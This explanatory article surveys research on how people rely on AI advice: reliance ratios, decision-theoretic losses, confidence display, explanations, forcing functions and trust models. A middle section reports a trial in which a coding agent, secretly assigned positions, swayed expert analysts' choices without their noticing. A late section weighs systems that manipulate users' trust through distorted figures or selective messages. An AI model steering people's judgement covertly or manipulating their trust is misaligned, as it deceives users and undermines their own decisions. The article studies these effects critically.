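In an invented example, a claims assessor judges 200 insurance claims as valid or invalid, first alone and then with an AI system's advice. Before she sees the advice, she and the AI are both right on 115 claims, only the AI is right on 45, only she is right on 25, and both are wrong on 15. She therefore gets 140 right alone (70 per cent), and the AI gets 160 (80 per cent). After seeing the advice, she adopts the AI's answer on 36 of the 45 claims where only the AI was right, and keeps her own on 10 of the 25 where only she was right. She keeps her answer whenever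 the two agree.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI | (115 + 36 + 15 + 15) / 200 | 90.5% |
| Switching | (36 + 15) / 200 | 25.5% |
| Accuracy of the team | (115 + 36 + 10) / 200 | 80.5% |
| Relative AI reliance | 36 / 45 | 0.80 |
| Relative self-reliance | 10 / 25 | 0.40 |

The team's accuracy is more than ten points higher than the assessor's and slightly higher than the AI's. But she gave up 15 of the 25 right answers that only she had, and the overall accuracy doesn't show this loss because she gained more on the other claims. If she had followed the AI every time, the team would have scored 80 per cent, so her own judgement added one correct answer in 200.

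The ratios also indicate whether the assessor can tell good advice from bad. Anyone who follows advice at random gets two ratios that add up to about 1, however often they follow it. For example, if she had followed the AI in a random 80 per cent of disagreements, her ratios would have been about 0.80 and 0.20. Her actual ratios add up to 1.2, so she has some ability to tell good advice from bad, though not much. Her second ratio is based on only 25 claims, so it could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.23 to 0.59.

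Reporting both ratios matters because a change to the software can improve one and damage the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations that included examples were more likely to adopt correct advice than people who saw explanations listing the features behind it, but they were worse at keeping their own right answers. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised the overall share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 or 3.8 points, depending on how the system presented its advice. But there was no sign that explanations made people better at spotting bad advice. People overrode wrong advice 37.7 per cent of the time with explanations and 40.0 per cent without, a difference that could be chance.

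Schemmer and colleagues' ratios leave out the claims that the assessor and the AI both got wrong. An older definition, which Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, counts anyone who ends up with the AI's wrong answer as having overrelied on it. By that definition, the assessor overrelied in 30 of the 40 cases where the AI was wrong. In 15 of those, she had already made the same mistake alone, so the AI did not cause it. A company might still want to count those 15 cases, because she might have looked again if the AI had disagreed.

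The ratios are also hard to use in practice because they require people to answer before they see the AI's suggestion. Twenty of the 22 experiments in the review collected this first answer, but most people at work see the suggestion straight away. An assessor who has to answer first may think harder about the case or defend her answer more stubbornly, so measuring her reliance on the AI can change it. Twenty of the experiments used lay participants and seven used a simulated AI system, so their ratios are poor predictions of what a trained assessor would do with software she uses every day.

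### Too much reliance, or reliance in the wrong cases

The ratios also depend on hindsight. Suppose an AI is right nine times in ten on a type of claim that the assessor finds difficult. Following it is the sensible choice, but she will accept a wrong answer on one claim in ten. Under the usual definition, that counts as overreliance.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that judging reliance in hindsight can produce contradictory findings. When a team does better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone, the person appears to have relied on the AI too little. Yet most of the team's errors may come from accepting the AI's wrong advice, which suggests that the person relied on it too much.

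A person's reliance level is the probability that she chooses the AI's answer when it differs from hers, regardless of who is right. Her results can be compared with two standards. The baseline is the expected score of the better of two simple policies, always following the AI or always following the person. The benchmark is the expected score of an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both answers, knows how reliable each party is on similar cases, and chooses between the answers. The gap between the baseline and the benchmark is the most that combining the person and the AI can add.

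Suppose anyone can see whether each of the 200 claims is standard or unusual. The assessor and the AI disagree on 45 standard claims, where the AI is right on 40, and on 25 unusual claims, where the assessor is right on 20. An ideal decision-maker would follow the AI on standard claims and the assessor on unusual ones. With the 115 claims that both got right, that makes 175 correct answers, compared with 160 for always following the AI. Teamwork could therefore add 15 correct answers, and the assessor added one.

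Guo and colleagues split the missing answers into two losses. The assessor followed the AI in 51 of the 70 disagreements, while the ideal number was 45. If the ideal decision-maker also had to follow it 51 times, she would take all 45 standard claims and, reluctantly, six unusual ones. Each of those six lowers the chance of a right answer from 80 to 20 per cent, so her expected score falls by 3.6, to 171.4. Those 3.6 answers are the **reliance loss**, the cost of following the AI too often. The remaining 10.4 are the **discrimination loss**, the cost of following it in the wrong cases. (Guo and colleagues divide both by the gap of 15, which makes them 24 and 69 per cent.)

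If the company told the assessor to be more sceptical, it would address only the reliance loss. She would gain much more from learning that unusual claims are the ones where she should trust her own judgement.

Guo and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. Gagan Bansal and colleagues had asked people to answer questions from the American law school admission test with an AI's help, and suspected that explanations failed to improve results because they made people rely on the AI too much. The reanalysis found that people did rely on it too much, but that this worsened their results very little. Most of the loss came from misjudging which of the AI's answers to accept. Guo and colleagues also re-examined an experiment on detecting fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing by considering the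 human's answer. No interface could have produced much complementarity there, so the experiment was badly suited to studying it.

The benchmark depends on how much information a perfect reader could find in each case, which is hard to know when every case is a different piece of text. For one estimate, Guo and colleagues assume that the ideal decision-maker could have predicted the observed outcomes. Under that assumption, she would answer 185 of the 200 claims correctly, since she would know who was right in every disagreement. They also group similar cases to get a lower, more cautious estimate, and their conclusions held under both. An employer should calculate both too, because relying on the higher one can lead to blaming people for missing clues that did not exist.

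### Questions with no right answer

All of these measures except agreement, switching and the weight of advice require a known right answer, which many professional decisions lack. An economist may have two sound ways to measure productivity, and a manager may have two acceptable candidates for a post. Adopting the AI's position in such cases doesn't count as overreliance, but the AI may still have made the decision. Deference is the broader term for adopting the AI's position, whether or not a right answer exists.

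Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) introduces an October experiment by the company's researchers. They wanted to test the common assumption that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the important decisions. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin report the results in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* The researchers recruited 50 people experienced in causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies cause and effect. Each participant spent about an hour with Claude Code evaluating a subsidised advice programme at a fictional farming cooperative. They had to estimate the programme's effect and recommend whether to extend it to all farms or end it.

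Along the way, they faced four analytical decisions. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, reproduces the two defensible options for each:

- measure productivity as yield per hectare, or as yield relative to operating costs
- compare farms after adjusting for their differences, or compare how much each group changed over time
- estimate the effect for all member farms, or only for those enrolled
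- count every farm equally, or give more weight to farms that produce more

For each decision, and for the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which option the participant's agent would favour. Hidden instructions told the agent to argue for that option honestly, without distorting the data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts did not know about the instructions.

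On the four analytical decisions, the analysts chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German trade report, analysts who had already taken a side switched in 60 per cent of cases when the agent disagreed with them. That was 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed.

### Why the coin flip matters

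A coin flip decided whether the agent favoured yield per hectare or yield relative to costs, so the two groups of analysts were, on average, the same kind of people with the same information. If one group chose yield per hectare far more often than the other, the agent's position must have caused the difference. Had the agent always recommended the same options, 86 per cent agreement would be weak evidence of its influence, because the analysts might have preferred those options anyway or the data might have supported them.

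Herdağdelen and colleagues found that analysts chose an option roughly 86 per cent of the time when the agent favoured it and 14 per cent of the time when it favoured the alternative, a difference of 72 points. This difference is a better measure of the agent's influence than the 86 per cent, which includes analysts who would have chosen the same option anyway. If no analyst chose an option merely to defy the agent, about 72 per cent of the decisions would have gone the other way had the coin toss that set the agent's preference landed differently. In the other 28 per cent, the analyst would have made the same choice whatever the agent favoured, and half of those choices happened to match the agent's.

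The same method would work in the hospital pharmacy. When two drugs treat a patient's pain equally well, the order checker could list them in random order. Suppose pharmacists choose a drug 65 per cent of the time when it is listed first and 40 per cent of the time when it is listed second. Listing it first then raises the share of times they choose it by 25 percentage points, and the hospital can measure this effect without deciding which drug is better. The hospital should tell its pharmacists beforehand that it runs such tests, even if it does not say when.

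The agent's position on the final recommendation mattered less. It moved the analysts' choice by 17 points, which could be chance (p = 0.069). But the agent's positions on the four earlier decisions alone predicted 82 per cent of the recommendations, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common one. Herdağdelen and colleagues did not plan this analysis in advance, so it needs confirmation. The result is plausible because the cooperative's board wanted a productivity gain of about 3 to 4 per cent, and the earlier choices determined how large the gain appeared. An analyst could therefore decide on the recommendation herself but base it on an estimate the agent had influenced.

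### Who the analysts thought had decided

After the trial, 52 per cent of the analysts rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77 per cent repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent in any answer. None suspected that someone had assigned the agent its positions. A questionnaire could not have identified the analysts most at risk either. 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, notes that neither their trust in AI nor their research experience reliably reduced the effect.

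Psychologists have seen similar denials in people who never used AI. The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with altered asking prices. The altered prices swayed both groups' valuations equally, but the students admitted this, while the agents credited their own professional judgement.

The analysts did not mention the agent, but this is weaker evidence of self-deception than it may seem. Someone who asks why you chose a statistical method wants to hear the reasons for it, and an argument can be sound even if it came from software. Most participants also remembered their decisions accurately. They may have considered the agent's argument, found it convincing and regarded the conclusion as their own. Herdağdelen and colleagues accept that they cannot tell whether people were persuaded or just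 went along with the agent.

Their record of the conversations supports the second explanation in a substantial minority of cases. According to KIberblick, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives in 39 per cent of decisions. The agent also stated its view before the analyst did in 77 per cent of decisions, and it rarely explained why a competent person might choose differently. Many analysts probably had no opinion for the agent to change. Either way, Turner is right that asking people how much they relied on AI does not fully measure its influence.

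### How far the result goes

The trial had only 50 participants and one task, which used synthetic data. The analysts knew the statistical methods but were new to farming, and nearly a third had no more than two years' experience in analysis. Someone who has worked for the cooperative for ten years would presumably have firmer views about how to measure its productivity.

Researchers register an analysis plan in advance so that they cannot choose the calculation that gives the most striking result after seeing the data. Herdağdelen and colleagues registered theirs after the first 17 participants had started. This weakness could hardly explain an effect of 72 points, but it is a reason for caution about borderline results, such as the 17 points for the final recommendation.

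Unlike an ordinary agent, this one also had instructions to take a side. Without those instructions, it still chose the same five options in 91 per cent of runs. Ordinary agents therefore have preferences too, although this check cannot show whether they would argue for those preferences as consistently.

In a separate comparison, according to 凤凰网, 55 per cent of the analyses that people did without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6 per cent of those done with the AI agent. The median time was also shorter with the agent, at 65 minutes rather than 90. But the people in the group without AI were self-selected and may have been less skilled or less motivated than the others, so it is unclear how much of the difference the agent caused.

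AI agents do not reduce errors in every setting. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) followed 20 professionals as they completed a data science hiring test with the same AI agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often gave up some speed to break the task into parts and check the agent's work.

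### Is this deference unreasonable?

If both options are defensible, an analyst who accepts the agent's choice has made no mistake. She saves time on a decision she might otherwise have made by habit, and her report may be better if the agent also prevents coding errors. People routinely adopt a colleague's preferred method for the same reasons. On this view, the experts in the trial were sensible not to argue over choices that didn't matter.

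That defence is persuasive when the choice changes nothing important, which an analyst can check by running the analysis both ways. In this trial, the choices appear to have affected the recommendation a great deal, and they also involved values. Weighting farms by production gives large farms more influence over the result than counting each farm equally does. A cooperative's members might disagree strongly about that, and they would expect someone to have thought about it on their behalf. Following the agent would count as delegating only if the analyst knew she had this choice and decided to leave it to the agent.

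Deference causes another problem when many people use the same system. If ten analysts choose their own methods and get different answers, the client can see that the result is uncertain. If all ten accept the same agent's preferences, their reports will agree, and the client may mistake that agreement for confirmation. 凤凰网 reports that the researchers who ran the trial warn of this false consensus.

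An agent may also choose methods for reasons that have little to do with the research question. The British innovation charity Nesta found that its AI analyst used one type of statistical model in the programming language R and reported a different kind of result in Python. Neither was wrong, but the choice followed the most popular software in each language. In another Nesta test, modelling choices changed the main result by up to 100 per cent. Nesta's analysts had concluded that the data violated the model's core assumptions, but the agent did not reach that conclusion in any run. An analyst who deferred to the agent would have treated an unsound method as one of several defensible options.

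## Bringing trust into line with what the system can do

The claims assessor's main problem was that she followed the AI on claims where she shouldn't have, so she needs a way to judge, for each claim, whether the software is likely to be right. Researchers have tested many ways to help people do this. Most change how people rely on a system, but fewer improve the decisions people make with it.

### Showing the system's confidence

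The simplest idea is to show, next to each answer, how likely the model is to be right. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested this on 72 online workers. The workers read eight facts about a person from the 1994 American census, such as age and occupation, and predicted whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. For each of 40 people, they first made their own prediction and then chose whether to submit it or the model's. Half the workers also saw how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people.

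Workers who did not see the model's confidence switched to its answer about equally often whether that confidence was high or low. Those who saw it switched much more often when it was above 80 per cent. Their trust was therefore better calibrated, but their final predictions were no more accurate.

The workers were right 65 per cent of the time on their own and the AI 75 per cent, and the AI was more accurate at every level of confidence. A worker who rejected a doubtful answer from the AI had nothing better to replace it with. When the AI was confident, the two mostly agreed already, so workers had little to gain from switching to its answer. Calibrated trust improves decisions only if the person does better than the AI where the AI is weak. Zhang and colleagues tried to give some workers an advantage by hiding marital status from the AI and telling the workers so. This made no clear difference,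 perhaps because the AI lost only about one percentage point of accuracy without it.

### When a well-calibrated figure misleads

An AI's confidence figures are calibrated if, for example, 60 per cent of the cases to which it gives a 60 per cent chance turn out that way. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) proved that even perfectly calibrated figures can prevent a sensible person who knows more than the AI from making the best decisions. They assume that she becomes more willing to act as either the AI's confidence or her own rises.

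In this invented example, a doctor and an AI system both judge whether each of 200 patients has a disease. The table gives the number who really have it.

| AI's estimate | Doctor suspects the disease | Doctor does not suspect it | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| **60%** | 50 of 80 (62.5%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 60 of 100 |
| **40%** | 34 of 40 (85%) | 6 of 60 (10%) | 40 of 100 |

The AI is perfectly calibrated, and the doctor's suspicions are informative too. When the AI's estimate is high, her suspicion of the disease usually comes from the same test results the AI used, so it adds little. When the estimate is low, her suspicion comes from something she noticed while examining the patient, and she is usually right.

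If the treatment is so risky that it is worthwhile only when the chance of disease is above 75 per cent, the doctor should treat the 40 patients in the lower left of the table and none of the 80 above them. But the AI's estimate is lower for the 40 than for the 80, so a doctor who takes a higher estimate as a stronger reason to treat cannot treat the 40 without also treating the 80.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose calibrating the figure separately for each level of the person's own confidence. The system would ask the doctor for her view first. If she suspected the disease, it would then show 85 per cent instead of 40. They proved that a person who responds sensibly to such figures can, in principle, reach the best decisions. To produce these figures, a hospital needs many past cases in which doctors recorded how sure they were.

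In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) tested the theory on 703 people with a card game. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed the colour of a card drawn at random from the pile, and rated their confidence. They then saw the AI's confidence and could change their guess. Three groups had the same perfectly calibrated AI, but the researchers controlled which cards each group tended to see. In one group, this made the AI's confidence fit poorly with the players' own.

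When their first guess was the worse bet, players in the two well-matched groups switched to the better one at least 15 percentage points more often than players in the poorly matched group. A fourth group played the poorly matched game with recalculated AI figures and switched only about two points more often than players who saw the original figures. The match between the two kinds of confidence seems to matter a good deal, but recalculating the figures closed little of the gap. Finer categories or more data might close more of it.

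### Showing less information

A loan officer who sees a 55 per cent chance of repayment may refuse the loan because it sounds risky, even if approving it is the better choice. If her screen shows only that the chance is above 50 per cent, she can't tell 55 from 90 and will probably approve both. In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) call replacing the exact figure with a range "coarsening". They calculated that the best cut-off is approximately the point at which someone relying on the AI alone would change their decision.

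They tested this on 150 loan officers, underwriters and processors, who judged simplified versions of real applications and earned ten cents for each correct decision. Some had no AI, some saw the AI's exact score, and the rest saw only whether the score was above a cut-off of 30, 50 or 70 per cent. In theory, 50 per cent was the best cut-off. Specialists given that cut-off were 4 percentage points more accurate than those who saw the exact score and 6 points more accurate than those without AI. They were also about 7 per cent faster than those who saw the exact score.

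Those 4 points closed 40 per cent of the gap between the specialists who saw the exact score and an ideal decision-maker. But the specialists had no useful information that the AI lacked, so the simpler signal helped by discouraging them from departing from its advice. A doctor who has examined the patient may need to know whether the AI's estimate is 51 or 99 per cent to decide how much weight to give her own findings. For her, the simpler signal could remove useful information.

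The benefit of AI assistance also varies from person to person. Men gained almost four times as much from it as women, though the two groups did equally well without it. Dreyfuss and Hoong estimate from past decisions that choosing a cut-off for each specialist would add another 2.5 points on average. To get that gain, an employer would have to keep a record of how each specialist decides.

### Explanations that help people check, and explanations that persuade

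Experiments often fail to show that explanations help people find the machine's mistakes. In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave nine people a bar chart showing how much each fact had contributed to the AI's prediction. Participants switched to the AI's answer about equally often whether the model was confident or not. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) suggest that people rarely work through each explanation and instead take its presence as a sign that the system is competent.

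Explanations can improve a team's results without helping people judge when the AI is right. Zhang and colleagues discuss an experiment by Lai and Tan in which explanations made people more accurate at spotting deceptive reviews. The AI was right 87 per cent of the time and people alone 51 per cent, so almost anything that made people follow the AI would have helped. People became more willing to accept its answers, whether those answers were right or wrong.

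Language models can write a fluent explanation for any recommendation. In *The Narrative AI Advantage*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues studied the effect of such explanations in a real competition run by MIT Solve, which funds projects with a social purpose. 72 experts and 156 community volunteers screened 48 entries to a global health challenge. Some worked alone, some saw a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4, and some also saw its written reasons.

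Screeners who saw the model's written reasons followed its recommendation 12 percentage points more often on subjective criteria, and experts were as susceptible as volunteers. The reasons made no significant difference on objective criteria. The model produced the recommendation and the reasons through the same process of text generation, so the reasons did not explain how it had reached the recommendation. Subjective criteria have no right answers, so the experiment cannot show whether the screeners' decisions got worse, but it does show that the reasons had the most influence where screeners were least able to check them.

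Screeners who clicked around more when the AI recommended failing an entry on objective grounds also overruled it more often, especially if they were shown its reasons. They may have been looking for evidence, or already disagreed and wanted support. An explanation is most useful for checking a recommendation if it points to something the reader can verify faster than she could redo the task. A screener can quickly verify "The budget on page 4 omits staff costs", but to check "The project lacks ambition" she would have to assess the project herself. A designer could withhold reasons of the second kind until she has recorded her own view.

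### Making people think before they accept

Doctors and pilots use checklists and deliberate pauses to interrupt quick, habitual judgements. Psychologists call these cognitive forcing functions. Buçinca and colleagues adapted the idea to AI advice in an experiment with 199 online participants, who looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75 per cent of the time. The experiment compared two ordinary displays of advice and explanations with three that made people wait or think:

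- The participant had to click a button to see the AI's advice.
- The participant answered first, then saw the advice and could change the answer.
- The participant waited 30 seconds for the advice.

When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people with the ordinary displays followed it 64 per cent of the time. With the forcing designs, that figure fell to 48 per cent, and the share who picked the right ingredient rose from 8 to 27 per cent. People who had no AI got 49 per cent of the same questions right, so the forcing designs recovered less than half of the accuracy lost with the ordinary displays. None of the three forcing designs was clearly better than the others.

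Overall accuracy was almost the same with the forcing designs (57 per cent) as without them (56 per cent). Because the AI was right on three-quarters of the questions, those averages imply that people's accuracy when its advice was good fell from roughly 72 to 67 per cent. The forcing designs made people more sceptical in general, without making them much better at telling good advice from bad. That is worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

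People also tended to do better when the AI was wrong if they were using designs they trusted and liked less. An employer who chose the design staff preferred could therefore end up with the one that protects them least from the AI's mistakes. When the AI was wrong, only people who enjoy demanding mental work improved significantly on the full task, which included choosing a good replacement. People who enjoy such work and people who don't improved by similar amounts at finding the ingredient to remove.

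A later test with a language model gave a less clear result. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review plans and drafts that GPT-4o produced for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Before giving a verdict, some participants had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, some had to work out what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and a control group did neither.

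People who looked for assumptions accepted faulty work least often. The difference was significant compared with people who considered a changed step, but not compared with the control group. But after the researchers adjusted for differences between tasks and participants, the odds of a correct verdict were less than half of those in the control group. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues recommend the assumptions prompt, but their data do not establish that it is better than no prompt. Participants found the question about a changed step more helpful, although people who were asked it accepted faulty work more often.

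### Training and labels

Training can prepare people for failures before they encounter them. *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration* (Johnson, Demir and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which 30 teams flew a simulated drone and photographed targets. Each team had a navigator, a photographer and a pilot. The navigator and photographer believed the pilot was a computer program, but it was a researcher following a script. The script had the pilot misunderstand messages and, in the last mission, fly towards an enemy location during a simulated cyberattack.

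Ten teams had training meant to calibrate their trust. The instructors told them that the pilot was still in development and made mistakes, and that they should keep trying if it did not respond. During practice, they also experienced one delay in its response. After five missions, these teams agreed more strongly with the statement "I trusted the pilot" than other teams did, though a longer questionnaire showed no significant difference. They were no better at overcoming the pilot's failures than a control group given only basic task training.

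Another ten teams practised with a pilot that sent and requested information early. They learned to do the same, photographed targets faster than the control group and overcame more of the pilot's failures. Johnson and colleagues had expected this training to help with equipment faults instead, so the result needs repeating. It is still a reason to teach people what to do when a system fails, as well as warning them that it will. Steadier trust after failures is not necessarily better calibrated, because trust should fall if the failures reveal something new.

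Warning people about one unreliable machine can also lower their trust in reliable ones. *Mutually Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Teams* (de Visser, Momen and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which people checked the image identifications of four drones. In one version, three drones were always right and the fourth was right 70 per cent of the time. People who knew this trusted the faulty drone least, but they also trusted the three perfect drones less, and checked them more, than people whose four drones were all perfect. Combining accuracy information with practice scenarios reduced this effect the most.

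A label that reads only "AI-generated" gives people even less information. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors*, asked education experts to review student work that came with a deliberately wrong score. Some thought a person had given the score and others thought an AI had. When the score was too harsh, the experts' corrected marks were 22 per cent further from the fair mark if the score was labelled as an AI's than if it was labelled as a person's. When the score was too generous, the label made no clear difference. Human review may therefore help students less when an AI, rather than a person, has marked them too harshly.

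Removing the label would not solve this, because reviewers, like the officers in the Chinese ship case, would not know that AI was involved. A more useful label would also show the system's record on similar work and whether it usually marks too harshly or too generously, so that reviewers know which errors to look for.

### Repairing trust after an error

De Visser and colleagues distinguish dampening, which lowers excessive trust, from repair, which raises trust that has fallen too far. Researchers have tried to repair trust by having machines apologise, explain the error, promise to do better or deny responsibility. An explanation may help a person predict when the fault will recur. A promise is informative only if someone has changed the system, and she learns little from an apology except that someone has noticed the error.

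In *Three Strikes and You Are Out!* (2023), Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert had people work with a robot that made several mistakes and responded to each with an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise. After repeated mistakes, none of these responses fully restored people's view of the robot as trustworthy. Apologies, explanations and promises had similar effects, and denials were the least effective.

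A robot that keeps making mistakes is less trustworthy, so an apology that fully restored people's trust would leave them trusting it too much. Trust needs repair only when it has fallen below what the system's current reliability justifies, for example because engineers have fixed the fault or because the error was a rare one. In a hypothetical case, the hospital's order checker misreads weights entered in pounds. A good message to the pharmacists would describe the error, list the earlier orders it affected, and report that the corrected version has read 200 test weights without a mistake. The pharmacists could then judge how much to trust it. The error rate could still be as high as about 1.5 per cent after 200 correct readings, so they would have reason to keep checking the weights of small children.

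### Systems that estimate trust

Some researchers want the machine to keep a running estimate of the operator's trust and adapt to it. A simple version, which Yaohui Guo and Jessie Yang developed for people working with robots, uses the Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a probability. It keeps two totals, *a* for good experiences and *b* for bad ones, and estimates trust as

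trust = a / (a + b)

In an invented example, an operator starts with *a* = 4 and *b* = 2, so her estimated trust is 4/6, or 0.67. Five successes raise *a* to 9 and her trust to 9/11, or 0.82. The system then fails once. People often react more strongly to a failure than to a success, so the model counts this failure as three bad experiences. That raises *b* to 5 and lowers her trust to 9/14, or 0.64, which is below its starting value. The system would need 14 more successes in a row to bring her trust back to 0.82.

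The model also predicts that her trust will settle near 0.75 if the system is right 90 per cent of the time. Each 100 cases add 90 to *a* and, because failures count three times, 30 to *b*, so her trust approaches 90/120. Anyone who weights failures this heavily will underestimate a fairly reliable system, however long they use it, unless something other than their own experience corrects them. A table of the system's results over the past year might do that.

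*Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (Williams, Chapman and colleagues, 2025) also models trust as responding differently to good and bad performance, but it estimates the size of each response from data on 51 people who supervised simulated robots searching for survivors. The researchers also grouped people with similar reactions, so that a system could start with a typical pattern instead of repeatedly asking a new user how much she trusts it.

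Other models infer trust from behaviour. In a hidden Markov model, a person is in one of a few states that nobody can observe directly, and she moves between them as she gains experience. Suppose she follows 90 per cent of the AI's advice in a state of high trust and 40 per cent in a state of low trust, and the two states are equally likely at first. If she rejects one piece of advice, the chance that she is in the high-trust state falls to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.6), or about 14 per cent. But she may have rejected the advice because it was wrong, and a model that leaves out this possibility would count her good judgement as distrust.

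In *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, Henrique and Santos (2025) use a contextual bandit, an algorithm that learns by trial which choice brings the highest reward in which circumstances. The algorithm estimates the best answer from the facts of a case and the opinions of the person and the AI, then marks each opinion as one to trust or not in that case. Henrique and Santos measure miscalibration as the difference between the rewards a team could have received with the best choices and those it did receive.

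In a test on data from three earlier studies, participants would have earned 10 to 38 per cent more by following the algorithm. Henrique and Santos have not tested it on people making live decisions. The algorithm does not estimate anyone's feelings of trust. In effect it adds a third adviser, and users would also have to decide how far to trust that one. It can learn only where someone eventually finds out which answers were right.

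### What a test pilot's hands can and cannot show

Flight tests of an optionally piloted aircraft, which can fly with or without a pilot on board, show why a system should be cautious about inferring trust from behaviour. In *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025) reviewed about 200 hours of tests of a two-seat aeroplane between 2021 and 2023. They compared the trust of two pilots and three engineers with the trust that each phase of the flight required. In their account, a pilot takes over when a phase requires more trust than he has, so a takeover doesn't necessarily mean that his trust has fallen.

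During take-off, the pilot kept a hand over the switch that disengaged the software. The risk had risen, so he demanded more of the system, but his trust had not necessarily fallen. While the aircraft was taxiing, pilots sometimes took over because the software accelerated and braked too gently for their liking. A system that classified these takeovers as distrust might have responded with reassurance about its safety, when the pilot was impatient.

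Pilots also accepted more violent test manoeuvres when they were flying than when the software was, although they knew that the software had finer control. This may have had less to do with undertrust than with how unpleasant it is to be thrown around by manoeuvres they weren't controlling. The five crew members drew their trust curves afterwards from video and flight data, and most of the authors work for Ribbit, the company that makes the software. The curves are therefore better as illustrations of how trust might vary than as measurements of it.

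### Is it manipulation?

A machine that estimates a person's trust and then acts to change it may seem manipulative. The worry is reasonable, because a company could use the same model to make users more careful or to sell them more of its product. *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, a 2024 paper, is about this possibility. Deception can even improve decisions. Nalisnick and colleagues cite an experiment by Vodrahalli and colleagues in which people tended to do better with distorted confidence figures than with accurate ones.

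One reply is that good colleagues do this all the time. A senior pharmacist who sees a trainee accepting everything the software suggests will tell the trainee about its mistakes. Nobody would call that manipulation, because the trainee can examine and dispute the evidence. An invented story about a patient's death might change the trainee's trust in the same way, but it would give her no sound reason for her new opinion.

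A designer could apply the following rule. A message meant to change someone's trust is acceptable if:

- it is true
- it would have been different if the system had been more or less reliable
- it would still work if the user knew exactly why she was seeing it.

Inflating a figure from 80 to 95 per cent to overcome a user's caution fails the first condition. Adopting a warm voice whenever the system estimates that trust is low fails the second, because an unreliable system could use the same voice. The third condition rules out true but selective messages, such as a chart of the system's best month shown only to doubtful users, because anyone who knew how the system had chosen the month would discount the chart.

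Coarsening the AI's signal can be acceptable. Dreyfuss and Hoong set out to modify the signal without deception, and a loan officer who knows the cut-off and the reason for it can still use the signal. Withholding advice is harder to judge. Henrique and Santos describe work by Noti and Chen in which showing people the AI's advice only in some cases improved results. This seems acceptable if users know about the policy and can ask for the missing advice, but not if they take silence to mean that the AI has found nothing wrong.

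Every interface has some tone and every designer has to choose what to show, so no rule removes the problem completely, but designers can test a feature on cases with known answers. If the feature makes people accept more right answers and no more wrong ones, it helps them judge the system. If it raises both equally, it only makes them more compliant. More compliance may still improve the average result when the AI is much better than its users, as it did in Lai and Tan's experiment, but the designer should not call it calibration.

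### Choosing an intervention

The right intervention depends on why people's trust doesn't match the system's reliability, so an employer should first measure where they trust it too much or too little. The suggestions below follow from the experiments, though most are supported by only one or two.

| What the measurements show | What to try first | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People follow the AI equally often in its strong and weak cases | Show its confidence for each case, adjusted for the person's own confidence if she has extra information | Decisions don't improve, because people are weak in the same cases |
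| People have no extra information and misread the scores | Show a yes-or-no signal with a published cut-off | Someone who does have extra information can't weigh it properly |
| People accept wrong answers that they would have got right alone | Ask for their answer first in the cases where an error is most costly | They reject more good advice and dislike the system |
| Written reasons sway people on matters of judgement | Link each reason to a fact they can check, and show the rest after they have given their view | The extra step becomes a formality |
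| One faulty part spoils trust in the others | Give a separate record for each part, and practise with realistic cases | Some of the distrust still spreads |
| People avoid a system after engineers have fixed it | Report the fault, the repair and the new test results | The fault returns, and people stop believing the reports |
| People notice failures but can't recover from them | Practise recovery and the exchange of information | Practice covers only the failures that someone foresaw |

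None of these will help much if the person doesn't have time to act on what she learns. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as the prompts accumulated, and a confidence figure on each prompt would have given them more to read.

Results from older systems may not apply to AI agents. Zhang's workers and Buçinca's participants each judged one short answer at a time, from a simple model or a simulated one. An agent makes many linked decisions, and no single confidence figure describes them all. It can also give arguments for its choices, which makes the finding on written reasons more relevant than the earlier work on charts. Asking people for their own view first is a promising way to limit deference, since the agent in Anthropic's trial with analysts usually stated its position before they did. But that trial did not test this approach, and the experiment on GPT-4o's plans suggests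 that a sensible-looking prompt may have no effect.

Agents also change often. After a user has spent months learning where one model fails, its replacement may fail elsewhere, while her trust still reflects the old model. Before she relies on the new model, her employer should give her its results for each kind of case and mark the kinds where it does worse than the old one.

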